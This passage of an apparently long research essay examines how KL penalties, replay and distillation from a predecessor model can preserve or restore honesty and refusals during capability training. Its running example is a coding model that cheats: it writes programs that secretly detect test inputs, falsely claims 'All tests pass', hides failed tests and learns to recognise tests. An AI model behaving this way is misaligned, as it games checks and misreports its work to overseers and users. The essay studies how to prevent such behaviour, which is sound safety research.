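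The guarantee weakens quickly as the divergence grows. At 0.5 nats the limit is 50 points, and at 2 nats it is 100, which rules out nothing. The formula uses the divergence for the whole answer, which is the sum over its tokens. An average of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens, and the limit is then 71 points.

Some training methods periodically replace the reference model with a newer copy of the student, so the limit applies only to the change since the last replacement. If each interval allows 0.02 nats, ten intervals could move a behaviour by as much as 100 points.

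### Rare situations

Developers usually control the average divergence over the training prompts, and a low average can hide a complete reversal on a few of them. Suppose the teacher warns the user in 99% of cases where a coding task would expose medical records, and the student does so in 1%. On such a prompt the divergence is at least

0.01 ln(0.01/0.99) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.5 nats

If one training prompt in 10,000 is of this kind, the reversal adds only 0.00045 nats to the average. Raising the success rate on an ordinary task from 20% to 80% takes at least

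0.8 ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.8) = 0.83 nats

and the student pays this on every task prompt. Losing the warning adds about 0.05% to the divergence that the new skill requires anyway. A penalty loose enough for the student to learn the skill will barely register the loss.

The model gets no reward for dropping the warning, but training on other prompts can remove it as a side effect. With β = 0.1, losing the warning lowers the average objective by 0.000045, as much as failing one more task in 22,000. Any change to the weights that removes the warning but improves task success by more than that will raise the objective.

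If the training data contain no such prompts, losing the warning incurs no penalty. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) make the same point about skills in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*: the usual KL term covers only the current task, so it can't guarantee that broader knowledge survives.

The opening case is less exposed to this problem, because failed tests are common in coding. But an admission is a small part of a long answer, so if the developer tracks divergence per token, a 4.5-nat reversal in a 10,000-token answer also averages out to 0.00045 nats per token.

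### How strong the penalty is in practice

Current recipes for reinforcement learning differ on whether to keep the penalty. The standard formula for GRPO includes it, but Phan and colleagues report that recent pipelines for training reasoning models often reduce or remove it to encourage exploration.

Where the penalty remains, it can be too weak to protect values. At the β of 0.001 that Cho and colleagues used for their largest model, the 4.5-nat reversal incurs a penalty of only 0.0045, even on a prompt where the disposition matters. Giving up honesty on that prompt would increase the student's net reward if it raised the pass rate by half a percentage point. A developer would need a β hundreds of times larger for the penalty to be an effective safeguard on the hard coding tasks above.

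### Protecting refusals by constraining the first words

The most direct evidence that such a constraint can preserve a safety behaviour comes from supervised fine-tuning. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which they call shallow safety alignment. Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. Starting its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the rate to 2.1%. Conversely, starting the safety-trained model's answers with five tokens of a harmful reply raised its attack success rate to 42.1%.

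They therefore designed a training objective that holds the first few tokens close to the original safety-trained model. Let ρ be how many times more probable the current model makes a training token than the original model did. The objective multiplies the ordinary SFT update for that token by

2 / (1 + ρ^β)

where β can differ by position in the answer. The multiplier starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more probable. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once training has made a token ten times more probable, the update shrinks to 2% of its normal size if β is 2, but only to 89% if β is 0.1. They also show that the objective can be derived from reinforcement learning with a separate KL penalty at each position.

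The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat were as follows. Warm-up means raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, and the constrained runs used it too.

| Training data | Measure | Before | Ordinary SFT | SFT with warm-up | First tokens constrained | All tokens strongly constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | ASR | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| | Task score | 25.5% | 51.7% | 51.9% | 50.1% | 42.5% |
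| Database queries | ASR | 1.5% | 15.4% | 3.3% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| | Task score | 14.9% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 98.5% | 92.6% |
| School mathematics | ASR | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| | Task score | 25.5% | 41.7% | 41.6% | 37.4% | 2.1% |
| 100 harmful examples | ASR | 1.5% | 88.9% | 89.4% | 4.6% | 0.5% |

The constraint worked very well against harmful examples. On harmless data, which is closer to capability training, warm-up alone gave almost the same protection as the constraint without reducing skill. Qi, Panda and colleagues offer a likely reason. The safety-trained model was very confident in openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the new examples went straight to the answer. This mismatch caused large early updates to the first tokens, which may have disrupted the openings of refusals as well. After ten steps of training on summaries, the ASR was already 22.1%.

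A strong constraint on every token kept the model safe, but its accuracy in mathematics fell from 25.5% to 2.1%, so the constraint did more than keep the model as it was. The choice of where to apply a penalty can evidently matter as much as its strength.

This method suits refusals better than the coding student's admission, because the admission comes at the end of an answer, where the constraint was weakest. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) selects tokens by identity instead of position. It compares a safety-trained model with its base version and picks the 50 tokens whose probabilities differ most on harmful questions. A developer could look for tokens associated with candour in the same way. Such a list might not be enough for broader values, since the tokens that carried an attitude to harm in Tang and Yen's experiment were mostly ordinary words and punctuation.

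A disposition may need less protection if it extends further into an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues also trained Llama 2 on 256 examples of answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, this model's attack success rate was 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original. When it was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples instead, the rate was 55.2%.

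### Self-distillation and forgetting

Other experiments train a model to match a version of itself that has more information. This teaches the model new skills and may also limit drift. The experiments mostly measure skills, and their results conflict on whether the method reduces forgetting.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) introduced self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. The student answers a question, and a copy of the model that is given an expert's example answer scores each token of the student's answer. They show that this amounts to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the reward for an answer is how much more probable the example makes it. The copy given the examples was 0.68 nats from the original model, while a model trained on the same examples by SFT was 1.26 nats away.

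Starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with an average of 65.5% on six tests of earlier skills, they got these results:

| New task | New task before | SFT: new task | SFT: earlier skills | SDFT: new task | SDFT: earlier skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 32.1% | 66.2% | 53.4% | 70.2% | 64.5% |
| Tool use | 42.9% | 63.2% | 56.0% | 70.6% | 65.4% |
| Medical questions | 30.1% | 35.5% | 60.2% | 40.2% | 65.4% |

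One of the six tests, TruthfulQA, measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. This makes it somewhat relevant to honesty, though it doesn't test whether a model admits its own failures. After the science training, the score fell from 47.9% to 36.8% with SFT but only to 46.5% with SDFT.

Hübotter and colleagues compared their related method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. After training on programming problems, the average score on tests of other skills fell from 43.5% to 42.4% with SDPO and to 41.8% with GRPO, an advantage of only 0.6 points for SDPO.

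Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Denser ≠ Better*, where they trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. SDPO learned the first tasks faster, reaching 56.4% on competition mathematics against 44.7% for GRPO. By the end, its mathematics score had dropped to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

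Their explanation is that matching a better-informed teacher can move a model further than success requires. Suppose the original model gives two equally good solutions a probability of 0.2 each and fails the rest of the time. Two students both reach a 90% success rate:

| | Solution 1 | Solution 2 | Failure | Divergence from original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 |
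| Nearest student with 90% success | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Student of a teacher shown solution 1 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.98 |

The teacher favours solution 1 because it has seen that solution, and the student learns this preference along with the skill. Wang and colleagues prove that the excess, here 0.43 nats, equals the divergence between the two students. The teacher scores every token, so training reinforces its habits of wording and formatting throughout the answer.

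A reward with a penalty for distance from a fixed predecessor doesn't have this flaw. If the reward is pass-or-fail, the optimal student is the one closest to the predecessor among all students with the same success rate.

How fast the teacher changes also matters. Hübotter and colleagues found that training eventually broke down when the teacher was always the current student. A frozen teacher gave 48.8% on programming, and one that slowly followed the student gave 49.3%. In Wang and colleagues' mathematics runs, a teacher that moved 5% of the way to the student at every step gave an average of 65.3% across five tests, below the original model's 67.4%. Replacing the teacher with the current student only every ten steps gave 72.9%. In the four-task sequence, the faster-moving teacher led to a complete collapse.

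Much of the conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons. SDFT forgot less than SFT, but Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues didn't compare it with reinforcement learning. SDPO had a small advantage over GRPO after one task but a large disadvantage after four. These differences don't explain why SDFT learned three tasks in turn without losing the earlier ones. The expert examples may have made SDFT's teacher more reliable, or the three tasks may have interfered with one another less.

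### Penalising drift on the wrong prompts

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested an explicit KL penalty while teaching models new facts from documents. They also introduced a form of self-distillation called DiSC. A frozen copy of the original model reads the start of a document and predicts a later sentence, and the student learns to make the same predictions without having read the start. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on invented news stories, the scores were:

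| Training | New facts | Following instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 80.7% | 49.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 40.9% | 65.8% | 24.5% |
| With a KL penalty (β = 0.1) | 40.1% | 69.8% | 27.6% |
| With LoRA | 35.6% | 75.9% | 43.5% |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate chosen to limit forgetting | 36.3% | 76.7% | 45.2% |
| DiSC, learning rate chosen to limit forgetting | 44.2% | 77.7% | 44.3% |

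The penalty recovered only a small part of the loss, and a lower learning rate helped much more. In a smaller Qwen model the penalty almost eliminated the loss in mathematics, but in a Llama model it made instruction following slightly worse. One likely reason for the poor results is that the penalty applied to news stories, while the damage appeared on instructions and mathematics problems.

Divergence measured on the training documents was also a poor predictor of forgetting. Its correlation with forgetting ranged from −0.55 to 0.54, though each correlation comes from only six training runs. This is a problem for a developer who hopes to monitor values through the average KL.

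Skills the original models had gained in post-training suffered most. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning tended to move models back towards their pre-trained behaviour. If dispositions follow the same pattern, that is another reason to start from a student whose pre-training already inclined it towards the teacher's values.

### Low-rank updates, weight penalties and replay

In this experiment, training with low-rank updates (LoRA) protected skills fairly well, but the model learned fewer new facts. LoRA may not protect values as well, since refusals weakened badly in Guo and colleagues' longer LoRA run even though general knowledge survived.

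A developer can also penalise changes to the weights themselves. Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, penalises changes more heavily for weights that matter more to earlier tasks. It depends on the developer choosing earlier tasks that exercise the disposition, so it can also fail to protect a rare disposition.

A simpler method is to average the weights from before and after training. Wang and colleagues tried this after training a model on mathematics with SDPO, which had lowered its score on logic puzzles from 81.6% to 74.5%. Moving halfway back to the original weights raised the score to 76.4%. A version that kept only the largest components of the change raised it to 79.4%, but the model's score on competition mathematics fell from 56.4% to 50.2%. Wang and colleagues did not measure the model's values.

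Replay addresses the rare-situation problem more directly by mixing prompts that call for the old behaviour into the new training. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a model with 2 million parameters learned four simple tasks, such as adding and sorting digits, one after another. Before each new task, the model generated examples of the earlier ones, and training on these eliminated forgetting. In a separate language-modelling test, a KL penalty on replayed text preserved earlier learning slightly better than ordinary training on the same text.

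The method also seems to work with reinforcement learning on larger models. Phan and colleagues found that training a vision-language model on reasoning alone lowered its performance on a perception task by 7%. Mixing in general data, and shifting weight towards whichever goals were still improving or unstable, raised performance on that task to 2% above the starting level.

To preserve values, a developer could replay prompts about privacy, harm and candour and penalise the student's distance from the teacher on them. Raising the share of prompts involving medical records from one in 10,000 to one in 100 raises the average penalty for losing the warning from 0.00045 to 0.045 nats. These prompts carry no reward for skill, so the developer can also set a much larger β on them without holding back the student's progress elsewhere. With β = 1 on the replayed prompts, a change that removed the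 warning would have to raise task success by about 4.5 percentage points to outweigh the penalty.

Replay covers only the situations the developer thinks to include, and it doesn't change which behaviour earns reward on the coding tasks. If cheating earns more reward on those tasks, the student could learn to be candid on the replayed prompts and still cheat when coding, much as Baines and colleagues' model could still describe its charter after it had mostly stopped following it.

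## Distilling from the predecessor again after capability training

Instead of holding the student near its predecessor throughout capability training, a developer can let the behaviour slip and repair it afterwards:

1. Before capability training, save a model that still behaves well.
2. Train the student for skill and accept some drift.
3. Choose prompts that call for the lost behaviour, such as coding tasks where a test is likely to fail, and use on-policy distillation on them with the saved model as the teacher.

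The last step amounts to the penalised objective from the previous section with the reward removed. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls a teacher used this way "a memory of a previous training stage".

### The company assistant

The clearest demonstration is an experiment that Thinking Machines published in October 2025. The company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents, so it trained Qwen3-8B on them. It measured the model's knowledge with questions about the documents and its behaviour with IF-Eval, which tests whether answers obey explicit instructions such as a word limit.

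| Model | Knowledge of documents | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents alone | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after distillation from the original | 41% | 83% |

The chat data were the original model's own answers to the prompts in Tulu 3, a broad public set. Mixing in these answers limited the damage, but no mixture prevented it. LoRA didn't prevent it either, and the model learned less with it.

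In the repair stage, the original Qwen3-8B scored the student's answers to Tulu 3 prompts unrelated to the company. The student regained four of the six points it had lost. Its knowledge score also rose by five points, although this stage included no documents. Perhaps the student had already learned some facts but couldn't use them until it was answering questions properly again.

This was a fairly easy case. The repair started from the milder run, so it doesn't show that distillation can undo a 40-point loss. The new knowledge also had little to do with the chat prompts, so the original model's lack of training on the documents hardly affected its scores.

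### Repair at the end of a longer pipeline

*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes the same idea at a much larger scale. The developers run reinforcement learning in stages for reasoning, agentic work and general quality, and each stage can weaken what the model learned in earlier ones. In a final distillation pass, the last checkpoints from earlier stages serve as teachers, and each scores the student's answers to prompts from its own reinforcement learning. The student needs to write only one answer per prompt, because the teacher's scores replace the usual comparison between several attempts.

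The general stage had trained the model to be accurate, empathetic and natural in tone, so this pass may restore some behaviour as well as skill. However, the report's account of the pass includes no scores from before and after it.

Z.ai had the prompts its teachers had trained on. A developer whose predecessor came from elsewhere may not, and two papers from the Chinese video company Kuaishou suggest that this matters. Chen, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation*, started with models specialised in medicine or role-play and tried to restore their general abilities. The original general model scored answers to 10,000 public prompts. A frozen copy of the specialised model scored answers to 10,000 prompts in its own field, to protect the new skill. Liu, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering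 General Capabilities via Uncertainty-Calibrated Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, then tried to improve on the method. Their results for medicine were:

| Model | Instruction following | Average of 13 general tests | Medical average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original general model | 84.7% | 59.5% | 56.5% |
| After medical training | 49.0% | 50.0% | 61.0% |
| After ordinary two-teacher distillation | 48.1% | 51.8% | 60.8% |
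| After Chen, Ou and colleagues' method | 59.9% | 54.3% | 59.4% |
| After Liu, Ou and colleagues' method | 71.5% | 55.9% | 61.0% |

Ordinary distillation kept the medical skill but restored no instruction following. For the role-play model, it raised instruction following from 67.7% to 78.0%, compared with 83.2% originally. The procedure evidently can't be relied on to work the first time, even for a behaviour that is easy to measure.

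Chen, Ou and colleagues found that the updates restoring general ability mostly conflicted with those protecting the specialism, so averaging them cancelled part of each. Their method instead makes three restoring updates, then one protective update, and concentrates on answers where student and teacher differ most. Another obstacle, according to Liu, Ou and colleagues, is that the student rarely writes the tokens its teacher would most strongly reinforce. They sample some answers with more randomness and keep those that contain stronger positive signals.

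### Behaviour that has almost disappeared

This second obstacle could be severe for a disposition that the student has nearly lost. Suppose that after a failed test the student either admits the failure, with probability p, or says nothing. The teacher admits it with probability t. Differentiating the reverse KL gives the strength of the push towards admission:

p(1 − p) × [ ln(t/p) − ln( (1 − t)/(1 − p) ) ]

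If the teacher admits 95% of failures, the push is 0.74 for a student that admits half of them and 0.0098 for a student that admits one in a thousand. The second student is much further from the teacher, but its first update is 75 times weaker. *OPDArena* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) derives the same weighting by the student's own probabilities for a full vocabulary.

With forward KL, the push is t − p, which is largest when the behaviour is missing. A developer could therefore begin with a short round of training on the teacher's admissions and then switch to on-policy distillation. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that a similar warm-up rescued failing attempts to distil mathematical reasoning. But imitating text carries risks. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises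 Safety*, the students that became easier to jailbreak after learning from o1-mini's answers also became worse at school mathematics.

### When the restoring teacher is weaker

By this point, capability training should have made the successor better than its predecessor, so distilling from the predecessor again could also undo those gains. Li, Zuo and colleagues tested this kind of distillation on JustRL-1.5B, a reasoning model made by applying reinforcement learning to an earlier model, R1-Distill-1.5B. Distilling JustRL-1.5B from that earlier model returned its mathematics scores almost exactly to their old level, erasing the gains from reinforcement learning.

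A 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family as the earlier model lowered the student to about the same level, even though this teacher's benchmark score was slightly higher than the student's. Such scores are therefore a poor guide to whether a teacher will damage a skill. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reports a similar decline even when the weaker teacher scored only the opening part of each answer.

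Distilling from the predecessor again limits the student to the teacher's ability, because on any prompt where the student has found a better method, the teacher's scores push it back towards the old one. Where the models differ only in behaviour, the developer wants this pull. This difference probably explains why the company assistant kept its knowledge while JustRL-1.5B lost its skill.

Coding is a difficult case because a single answer can show both the new skill and the loss of the old behaviour. Suppose the student's fix includes 20 tokens, each of which the student gives a probability of 0.8 and the predecessor only 0.1. Each token scores ln(0.1/0.8), or −2.1, for a total of −42. The student then falsely writes "All tests pass", counted here as one token, to which it gives a probability of 0.9 and the predecessor 0.01. That scores −4.5, so most of the correction falls on the good code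 rather than the false claim.

The developer could avoid this by scoring only the student's final report to the user, not the code. Training on the report could still affect the code, since both depend on the same weights, so the developer could also use a frozen copy of the improved student as the teacher on ordinary coding tasks, as the Kuaishou teams did for medicine.

A different solution is to transfer the change that training made to a weaker model, instead of the weaker model's whole behaviour. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) does this for skills, using the difference between two weaker models to build a teacher close to the student. For candour, the two models could be the predecessor before and after its honesty training. The student's target would then be

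student's probability × (predecessor's probability after / predecessor's probability before)

rescaled to add up to 1. If honesty training raised the predecessor's admission rate from 20% to 95%, it multiplied the odds of admission by 76. A student that now admits 10% of failures would get a target of 89%. If that training hardly changed how the predecessor writes code, the ratio for code tokens is close to 1 and the student keeps its own methods.

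Xu, Ye and colleagues tested a similar construction on mathematics. Distilling only the change that SFT had made to an 8-billion-parameter teacher reduced a 4-billion-parameter student's average drop on other tasks from 1.9 to 0.9 points. Nobody seems to have tried this with honesty, which would require a copy of the predecessor from before it was trained to be honest.

*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* also uses the change in a weaker teacher, but only to amplify updates that the student's own rewards already support. An 8-billion-parameter student averaged 51.9% on mathematics over the course of training, compared with 39.4% under ordinary distillation and 38.7% for its 4-billion-parameter teacher. In writing style, the student stayed closer to a model trained by reinforcement learning alone than to the teacher. This is fine for mathematics but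 bad for inheriting values, because a reward that ignores candour provides no systematic push towards it for the method to amplify.

### Situations the predecessor never reached

A more capable student will reach situations its predecessor could not have, such as finding an obscure flaw in a testing system after hours of work. The predecessor can still assign a probability to every token the student writes there. Whether those probabilities reflect the predecessor's values depends on how much of the situation it has to understand.

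If the log shows a failed test and the student writes "All tests pass", the predecessor needs little programming skill to assign a low probability to the claim. But if the student's program secretly checks for the test inputs, the predecessor may not detect the cheating, and its scores will then mostly reflect how familiar the code looks.

Li, Zuo and colleagues found that teachers' scores became less reliable further into a long answer, and that training instability began in the later tokens and spread to earlier ones. This is a particular concern for admissions, which tend to come at the end. The scores were still somewhat informative, since even teachers that failed to improve a student tended to give its correct answers better scores.

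A developer could make the predecessor's task easier by giving it information that the student doesn't have, as in self-distillation. For example, a stronger reviewer might tell the predecessor that the program passes only because it recognises the test inputs. The predecessor would then have to respond honestly to the problem without having to discover it. This helps only with misconduct that the reviewer can find.

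### What distillation itself makes a student forget

Restoring one behaviour can also damage others. Xu, Ye and colleagues trained five Qwen base models on mathematics with several methods and teachers, then tested them on mathematics and on seven other tasks, including general knowledge and instruction following. For Qwen3-8B, the changes in percentage points were:

| Training | Mathematics | Other tasks |
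|---|---|---|
| SFT | +16.0 | −2.8 |
| RLVR | +14.1 | +0.8 |
| On-policy distillation from the SFT model | +13.0 | −4.1 |
| On-policy distillation from the RLVR model | +14.2 | +0.8 |
| On-policy distillation from a larger base model | +0.2 | −1.1 |

All three distilled students learned from text they had generated themselves, but they forgot very different amounts, so the teacher's training evidently mattered as well as the source of the text. A better teacher could also do more harm. Qwen3-8B Base outscored Qwen2.5-7B Base on both groups of tests, yet distilling from it lowered the smaller model's scores by 1.9 points in mathematics and 2.7 points on the other tests.

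Xu, Ye and colleagues suggest that a teacher with different pre-training passes on many general preferences unrelated to the task. A copy of the student saved before capability training may therefore be a safer teacher for the repair than a predecessor from another model family, though it has only the values that the first distillation gave it. They also found that forgetting followed changes in the model's predictions on the other tasks more consistently than changes in its predictions on mathematics. A developer should therefore measure drift on prompts outside the repair set during a repair.

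### Whether values come back

A search of recent work found no experiment that distilled from an earlier model after capability training and then measured honesty, harm avoidance or refusals. The recovery results above concern instruction following and general skill. They may not extend to honesty, because a model seldom gains reward by ignoring a word limit but may lose reward by admitting a failure.

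*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest safety result. The teacher is the student itself with an internal refusal signal added to its activations, so it refuses almost everything, including harmless requests. The student learned from this teacher on just 100 harmful prompts, and the loss covered only the 50 tokens most associated with refusal. Qwen2.5-7B's average attack success rate fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, while its general score went from 68.9% to 69.2%. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the attack success rate fell only from 3.8% to 3.5%. On-policy distillation can therefore strengthen refusals with little loss of skill, but these models had not lost their refusals beforehand.

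*ThinkSafe* (2026) fine-tunes models whose safety had suffered from reasoning training on refusals they write themselves. In a model with 0.6 billion parameters, this came close to on-policy self-distillation in both safety and reasoning, and took much less time. The training signal that restored safety again came from the student, not from a predecessor. The choice of restoration method also affects capability. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on short, standard refusals restored refusal behavior but substantially weakened reasoning.

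*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes copying the direction associated with refusal from the original model into the fine-tuned model's weights, with no further training. This could restore refusals with less compute than distilling again, but there may be no comparable direction for a complex disposition such as candour about one's own work.

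Even a successful repair may not extend beyond the prompts that the developer used. A narrow set of prompts can be enough within one field. Thinking Machines roughly matched a teacher's performance in competition mathematics by training repeatedly on a single problem. But Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, found that close agreement on familiar tests can hide losses elsewhere. Their 8-billion-parameter students reached 99% of a 32-billion-parameter teacher's score on tests close to the training data. On harder competitions, the students fell 3 points below their own starting level, even though the teacher outperformed them there too. Changing a training set of school problems to include 10% broader problems removed the loss.

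Refusals can have a similar gap. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two versions of a reasoning model that other researchers had retrained for safety. Both refused every harmful request stated directly, but they refused less reliably when they had to infer the harmful aim from fragments of a long text. Likewise, a student that again admits its mistakes in conversation may still hide them in a long coding task. A developer needs to test the repair on kinds of work that the restoring prompts did not cover.

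### Cost and risk compared with a penalty

Repair probably takes less computing power than a penalty, because it needs the predecessor only at the end of capability training, whereas a penalty requires the reference model to score the student's answers throughout. In a separate test by Thinking Machines, reinforcement learning took 70 steps to reach a certain level in mathematics, and distilling the result into a fresh copy of the starting model took fewer than 10. The company estimates that distillation took 50 to 100 times less computing power. Restoring a disposition might be similarly quick, since the predecessor already has it, but the Kuaishou results show that restoration can fail.

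Repair also lets the student explore freely during capability training. A penalty strong enough to protect honesty on hard tasks can stop the student from learning to solve them, but a student that will be repaired later can diverge from its predecessor as much as the rewards favor.

Distilling again only after capability training leaves the disposition unprotected during that training. If cheating earns reward, months of training may make it so habitual that the student gives almost no honest answers for on-policy distillation to reinforce. The student may also learn to recognise tests, which would make it harder to tell whether the second distillation had worked. And if some of the student's apparent gain in skill came from cheating, successful distillation will lower its measured performance, which may tempt a developer to stop early.

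The two methods can be combined. Thinking Machines suggests alternating between learning and repair. This would let a developer restore candour while the student still shows it fairly often, and a light penalty on prompts that test values could slow the decline between repairs. The repair can also include varied prompts that the earlier model scores. When Wang, Zhou and colleagues added coding prompts scored by the original model to a distillation run on school mathematics, the student's score on a harder competition rose by 6.7 points and its school mathematics score fell by only 0.2. These methods don't remove the incentive to cheat, so the student is likely to become dishonest again if the developer resumes training with the same faulty checker.
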